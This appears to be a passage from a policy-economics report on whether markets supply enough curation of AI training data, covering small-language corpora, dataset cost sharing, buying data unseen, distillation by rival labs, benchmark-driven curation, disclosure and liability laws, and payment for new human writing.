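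People who speak languages with little text online have the most to lose from each page withdrawn from training data. Suppose a language has 1 billion tokens on the open web. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, repeating that text in training can make it worth at most about 16 billion fresh tokens. If a few newspapers withdraw 200 million tokens, the limit falls to about 12.8 billion. A developer of an English model could replace the same number of tokens from the trillions of others available.

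The Norwegian experiment with books and newspapers, described earlier, suggests the missing text would matter. Licensing may not bring it back, because the known deals favor large publishers, and Purcell says AI companies are not calling even mid-sized English-language publishers. A small-language newspaper that blocks crawlers may therefore earn nothing from licensing, while its readers get a model that works less well in their language. Shared datasets do not always help these readers either. DCLM-Baseline, for example, keeps only pages its language filter identifies as English.

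## Do market incentives supply too little curation?

Markets probably supply too little of some kinds of curation, though nobody has measured the shortfall. Companies have strong reasons to pay for filtering that raises benchmark scores, and they may spend too much on it in total, because each one cleans the same web pages. They have weaker reasons to pay for reliability that customers can't check, or for filtering that mainly protects the public.

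A market undersupplies something when its total value to everyone exceeds its cost, but no single buyer gains enough to pay for it. A developer that underestimates the value of good text has a different problem, because it would profit from correcting the mistake.

### Sharing the cost of a dataset

Curated text is a nonrival good, since one company can train on it without leaving less for others. Suppose a dataset costs $10 million to make and is worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost, but none of them would pay the $10 million alone.

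If the five companies split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and gain $2 million after that cost. But if the dataset will be public, each company does better by letting the other four pay for it, and if all five wait, the dataset doesn't get made.

A vendor can solve this problem if it can keep the data from companies that don't pay. At $3 million each, it would collect $15 million, and every buyer would still gain $1 million. Nonrivalry therefore doesn't cause a shortage by itself. The vendor's job gets harder when buyers value the data differently and it has to charge them all the same price. Suppose the dataset is worth $6 million, $5 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2 million to the five companies, which still adds up to $20 million:

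| Price | Companies that buy | Vendor's revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $6 million | 1 | $6 million |
| $5 million | 2 | $10 million |
| $4 million | 3 | $12 million |
| $3 million | 4 | $12 million |
| $2 million | 5 | $10 million |

The vendor can earn at most $12 million, so it will make a dataset that costs $10 million. But at least one company won't get it, even though giving that company a copy would cost almost nothing. If the dataset cost $13 million, no vendor would make it. Charging each buyer a different price would help, but the vendor would need to know what the data is worth to each one.

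The best-known economic analysis of this problem is a 2020 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. As Oderinwale and Kazlauskas summarize it, data is nonrival, meaning many companies can use it at once, which creates increasing returns to scale and puts private incentives in conflict with efficiency. A company may hoard data for fear that a rival would use it to take its customers, even if sharing would benefit the economy as a whole. Jones and Tonetti propose giving consumers ownership of data about themselves, which they could sell to many companies. In their model, data, such as driving records, is a by-product of what people buy and do. The paper therefore better supports the claim that companies share too little of their data than the claim that they spend too little on producing it.

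Public datasets are the main remedy in use. Once an organization publishes a corpus like FineWeb, every developer can train on it, including those that would not have paid for it. Free corpora also hold down the price of similar text, which helps buyers but gives vendors little reason to make a slightly better version.

Public datasets also leave gaps. DCLM-Baseline covers only English, and its filter may discard too much data for the largest training runs. Datasets become outdated, so someone has to keep paying to maintain them.

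### Buying data unseen

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in the sale of information. Buyers can't know what information is worth until they see it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think the problem is especially acute for data, because a buyer who inspects a dataset can keep a perfect copy.

If sellers refuse to let buyers inspect data before purchase, good datasets can disappear from the market. Suppose half of the datasets on offer are worth $10 million to a buyer and half are worthless. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $5 million. A good dataset that costs $6 million to make then loses money, so vendors stop making it.

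Some of the clearest evidence of cheating comes from China. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes an order worth 5 million yuan (about $700,000) that passed through so many subcontractors that the price fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. The first 5 percent was carefully labeled and the rest was padding. A buyer who looked only at the beginning would have approved it, but random checks would have caught the fraud almost at once, since the chance that three randomly chosen items all come from the good 5 percent is one in 8,000.

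Random checks reveal padding but can't show whether genuine data improves a model. To test that, buyers run ablation tests, training one version of a model with a vendor's data and one without it. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Chinese developers have started to run such tests and blacklist vendors whose data fails. Both articles are about data for the later stages of training, where a small dataset can have a visible effect. Ablation tests work less well for pretraining text. In the lawsuit against Meta, for example, an expert found that a single book's effect on benchmark scores was no larger than random noise.

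The marketplace that Jia and colleagues propose would run small training tests itself, so that buyers could see the results without receiving the data. They acknowledge several unsolved problems. A detailed description alone might give away much of a dataset's value, and testing millions of datasets for thousands of tasks could require too much compute.

Neither inspection nor testing shows whether a seller has the right to sell the text. Jia and colleagues cite an audit of more than 1,800 datasets, which found that over 70 percent had no license information. Where a license was listed, it was wrong more than half the time.

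Oderinwale and Kazlauskas take some encouragement from other markets such as grain, where buyers and sellers argued constantly about quality until official grades and standard contracts settled most disputes. But a bushel of wheat is worth about the same to every mill, whereas a collection of medical papers is worth little to a developer that already has most of them. A grade could show that a dataset is clean and legal, but not how much it would help a particular buyer.

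Arrow's paradox also matters less for pretraining than these examples suggest. A developer that filters Common Crawl for itself knows what it's getting because there is no seller. The paradox mainly discourages companies from specializing in curation and spreading the cost by selling the result to many developers, as in the earlier example. Developers are therefore more likely to do the same work separately.

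### Copying through a model's outputs

A company that pays for better data can lose part of its advantage when rivals train on its model's answers. Developers routinely use this technique, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. When competitors use it without permission, it weakens the incentive to pay for better data.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September 2026, Anthropic had described five campaigns with nearly 200 million exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba, according to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling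 models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot that month.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. If the later ones were equally long, 200 million would contain about 2 trillion to 5 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text even for pretraining, although some of it would be the copier's own questions.

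It is less clear how much money copying saves. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that trained on American models' answers. The agencies conclude that distillation greatly reduced the companies' costs and development time. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of data taken from American models.

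The advisory's list of models doesn't support that last point very well. Most of the American models it links to DeepSeek's V3 and R1, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after the original V3, for which DeepSeek published the figure, so they could only have helped with later versions.

Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in China's state-run *Global Times*. Tian calls distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back competitors. The technique is common, as Anthropic says, but that does not answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

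Copying reduces the incentive to invest if rivals catch up before the original developer has recovered its costs. Suppose better data costs $20 million and earns its developer an extra $2 million a month until rivals catch up. The data would earn $48 million if that took two years, but only $14 million, less than it cost, if it took seven months. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by roughly seven months since 2023, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. However, many things besides copying affect that gap.

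There is little sign that copying has made developers stop investing. It doesn't seem to fully replace buying data, either. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to an estimate that the AI newsletter Roko's Basilisk attributes to two entrepreneurs in the business. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest copying campaign, is reportedly leading an investment of about $300 million in UniPat, a Chinese data company.

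According to CNAS, nobody has measured the effect directly because researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data. At full size, this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also need the Chinese developer's own training data.

Copying also spreads the value of a nonrival good to more users, often at lower prices, so preventing all of it would not necessarily be best for the public. AI companies apply different rules to themselves. Vincent points out in *live by the free content for training* that their terms of service forbid customers to collect outputs in bulk and train a new model on them, while the companies do not fully disclose their own training data.

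Those terms are the main legal protection, but they are hard to enforce against a company in another country. In April 2026 a House committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the US government to identify and punish unauthorized distillation. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, warned the Senate that month that some countermeasures could backfire by making American companies less competitive. The agencies' recommendation to subtly alter the answers sent to suspected copiers has a similar risk, because a legitimate customer who was wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

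### Vendors that serve rivals

A company can also lose its advantage through data vendors, because a vendor that it teaches to produce good data may then sell to its competitors. *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* (Buteau) says that when Meta bought a large stake in the vendor Scale AI in 2025, Google reportedly planned to stop using Scale for fear that Google's plans would leak. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that a rival vendor, Surge AI, benefited. Buyers can demand exclusive rights, as in deals that Huxiu describes in China, but then one company bears the whole cost of data that many could have used.

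Some American policymakers want to restrict sales of training data to Chinese developers. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the United States limits exports of advanced chips but has no comparable rule for training data. He proposes that the Justice Department write one covering data made to a customer's specifications but not public datasets. Fenkell (2026) reports in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* that two House committees recommended in November that Congress examine such sales. Fenkell works for Scale AI, which doesn't sell to Chinese developers and so would gain if its competitors had to stop. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and seek more customers there, including Chinese developers.

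Whatever its security benefits, a ban would make the cost-sharing problem worse, because vendors would have fewer buyers to share the cost of each dataset. The effect might be small, since Roko's Basilisk puts Chinese developers' share of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at about 2 percent.

### Reliability that customers can't check

Customers can compare prices and benchmark scores before they choose a model, but finding out how often the model is wrong takes a lot of work. If one model gets 1 percent of answers wrong and another 2 percent, a customer would have to check about 2,300 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few people will do that for a monthly subscription, so a developer that pays to halve its error rate may not gain many customers.

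Developers have a reason to curate for published scores. For example, when Microsoft chose the data mix for phi-4, it rejected one that had the same average score as the chosen mix and better factual recall, although the chosen mix must have done better on some other tests.

Huxiu reports that some data companies in China deliberately create benchmarks on which existing models do badly, then sell developers training packages drawn from the same source as the questions. These packages raise a model's benchmark score but may not make it any more useful to users.

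Even honest benchmarks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, after a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent), according to Huxiu. A developer that chose its training data by such a test would partly be fitting the data to the test's mistakes.

Customers don't have to do all the checking themselves. Large companies can test models on their own work before signing a contract, and everyone can learn from a published test. The Google exam described earlier included 3,264 answers from each model, enough to detect differences that an individual would miss. Google published it even though an OpenAI model came first. If more buyers considered such results, developers would have a stronger reason to improve consistency. But test results are also nonrival, so the market may supply too little testing as well.

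### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. The template covers the main public datasets, the most heavily used websites and general information about licensed, user and synthetic data. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and older ones have until August 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start imposing fines in August 2026.

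California's disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to post a summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, including whether and why they cleaned or otherwise modified the data. The AI company xAI sued to block the law, arguing in part that it would force companies to reveal trade secrets. State AI laws also face federal opposition. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that created a task force to challenge these laws, and a March 2026 White House request that Congress replace them with a single federal framework.

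Both laws give copyright owners more useful information than they give customers. A newspaper that learns a developer used its website can ask for payment or sue. A customer who learns that the developer "removed low-quality text" still doesn't know how often the model is wrong. Jurcys and Fenwick report doubts about the benefit even to creators, since large rights holders can act on the information more easily than individual writers.

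The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. These requirements apply to particular uses, not to the pretraining text of general-purpose models. The results of standard reliability tests might be a more useful disclosure for ordinary customers, who could compare them directly.

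### Harm to outsiders and liability

Some errors hurt people who never chose the model, such as a patient whose doctor relied on a wrong answer. Suppose better curation costs $5 million, would let the developer charge its customers $3 million more, and would prevent $4 million of harm to other people. It is worth $7 million in total, but the developer would lose $2 million by paying for it. If the developer had to compensate the people it harmed, curation would also save it $4 million and would therefore be profitable.

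Cost alone doesn't explain why a large company would skip the cheaper kinds of filtering. Running O'Brien and colleagues' filter for dangerous biology on 15 trillion tokens would take about 79,000 GPU-hours and cost $120,000 to $240,000, a tiny part of a leading model's budget. A company might still hesitate because a mistake in the filter could weaken the model's useful abilities. Developers publish so little about such filters that outsiders can't tell how many use them.

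Liability law is changing faster in Europe than in the United States. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states must apply it to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage and some lost data, but not for money lost on a bad investment or time wasted on a false answer. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

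American courts have not settled when developers are liable for false statements their models produce. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a user that Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that the model makes mistakes, and the user had not believed the answer. If such warnings are often sufficient to avoid liability, developers have less reason to prevent errors.

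Stronger liability might not improve training text, because a developer could respond by refusing medical and legal questions, which costs less than improving the answers. It is also hard to prove that poor curation caused a particular false answer, since even a model trained only on true statements would make some errors. Making developers liable for the harm a false answer causes, rather than for bad training data, would remove the need for that proof and let them choose the cheapest way to prevent the harm.

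### Paying for new writing

Incentives also matter for the people who write the text. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and co-authors found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites where people used ChatGPT less. New posts got about as many votes as before, so the site had not lost only its worst questions. This is some of the best evidence that AI can reduce the supply of useful new text, but it doesn't show that the lost posts would have been worth the effort of writing them.

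*Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither of the usual legal positions would solve the problem. If companies can train on everything for free, writers earn nothing from it. If companies have to buy permission from each writer, a company with few competitors can hold the price down. A simplified example shows how this reduces quality.

Suppose an article of quality q is worth $100 × q to an AI company and costs its writer $50 × q² in time and effort. The joint gain is

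100q − 50q²

which is largest at q = 1, where it equals $50. If the company offers p dollars per unit of quality, the writer earns pq − 50q² and therefore chooses q = p/100. The company keeps (100 − p) × p/100, which is largest when p is 50. At that price the writer produces a quality of only 0.5, and the joint gain falls to $37.50.

Dai and colleagues also find that the price cut is largest for the most original writers, because an AI company prefers text that is representative of what others write. They call this the originality penalty, and it could worsen over time. As models improve, people rely on them more when writing, so new text becomes more similar and models trained on it get worse. In Dai and colleagues' analysis, this can happen even if the company keeps buying new text from people.

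They propose an intermediary that negotiates for all the writers together and pays each according to their contribution. In the example, it could pay the writer $100 per unit of quality, minus a fixed fee of $30, and charge the company the same amount. The writer would then choose q = 1 and earn $20 instead of $12.50, while the company would gain $30 instead of $25.

No one has tried this theoretical design, which assumes that the intermediary knows how much effort each writer made and what it contributed. In practice, estimates of both are uncertain, and companies can manipulate them, as an earlier section explained. Dai and colleagues present the design as a benchmark, not a finished policy. The originality penalty also needs testing against real prices, since vendors already pay experts well for rare knowledge when they commission new work.

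Collective licensing is the closest existing arrangement. One organization licenses the works of many owners and divides the fees, as music societies have done for decades. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans in 2025 for a license covering AI training. Some European countries also allow extended collective licensing, which covers owners who never joined unless they opt out. In the United States, publishers who jointly set a price could break antitrust law. The US Copyright Office advised in May 2025 that the licensing market should develop without government intervention for now. According to Jurcys and Fenwick, the White House has suggested that Congress explore voluntary licensing, while a bipartisan Senate bill would make developers liable for training on works without consent.

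Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate licenses for individual creators, which could make millions of small deals practical. This would reduce the cost of bargaining, but in Dai and colleagues' model, writers are underpaid even when bargaining costs nothing. Agents would have to bargain as a group to overcome a dominant buyer's power, and Jurcys and Fenwick list collusion between agents as a danger.

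### Could companies be curating too much?

The strongest evidence against a general shortage of curation is that companies already compete on data. Depue argues that data will become a "major moat" and attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity partly to focused data collection. AI companies pay data vendors billions of dollars a year, and businesses rarely spend that much on something rivals can copy immediately.

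Competition can even push spending too high. Suppose a dataset would earn a company $12 million if no rival had anything similar, but $8 million of that would come from customers who switched from equally good competitors. The company would pay $10 million for the dataset, although users would gain only $4 million in total. Its rivals have the same incentive, and if they all buy similar datasets, none of them gains an advantage over the others.

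Secrecy adds to the waste because each company extracts, deduplicates and filters much of the same text for itself. Depue thinks leading models have been so similar because companies trained them on "substantially the same internet." This duplication means an industry can spend too much on curation and still have too little good data. In the example of the $10 million dataset, suppose each of the five companies spends $3 million on a weaker version of its own. Together they spend $15 million, 50% more than the shared dataset would have cost, and all end up with worse text.

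The GPU time for ordinary filtering is a minor part of this waste. If ten companies each did the test runs and scoring behind FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the nine duplicates would cost about $1.2 million to $2.3 million. Duplicated wages and large rewriting projects probably cost much more.

Some duplicated curation work is useful because nobody knows the best method in advance. If every team had agreed in 2024 to share FineWeb-Edu and stop curating, they would have missed that DCLM-Baseline could reach a higher score with half the training text. It may be best for teams to share routine work, such as text extraction and deduplication, and compete on filters.

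### What would show a shortage?

Total spending on curation can't show whether the market supplies too little of it, because the total includes duplicated work and is a poor measure of quality. To find a shortage, researchers would need to identify a dataset that nobody is making, estimate its total value to all developers and users, and compare that with its cost. A public funder could test for a shortage by paying for a few such datasets, chosen by lottery from a longer list of good proposals. If the funded datasets saved many developers more in total than they cost to make, and nobody made the unfunded ones, that would be strong evidence that the market supplies too little curation.

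Savings from existing public datasets could partly test whether the market supplies too little curation. Suppose 50 teams each saved 10,000 GPU-hours by using FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. Together they would have saved 500,000 GPU-hours, almost six times the GPU time used to make the datasets, though no single team would have saved as much as was used. Nobody has published a count of the actual savings. Such a count would show the value of sharing these datasets, but not how many similar ones are missing.

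Researchers could test the argument about reliability by publishing consistency scores for some tasks and keeping the scores for other tasks private. If later models improved much more on the published tasks, that would indicate that developers could have made models more consistent but had too little reason to. Europe's new liability rules may provide another test, if developers disclose enough to show whether they spend more on accuracy for products sold there.

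None of these studies exists yet. The available evidence shows that the conditions for undersupply are present, especially for reliability and public safety, but not how much useful curation goes undone.
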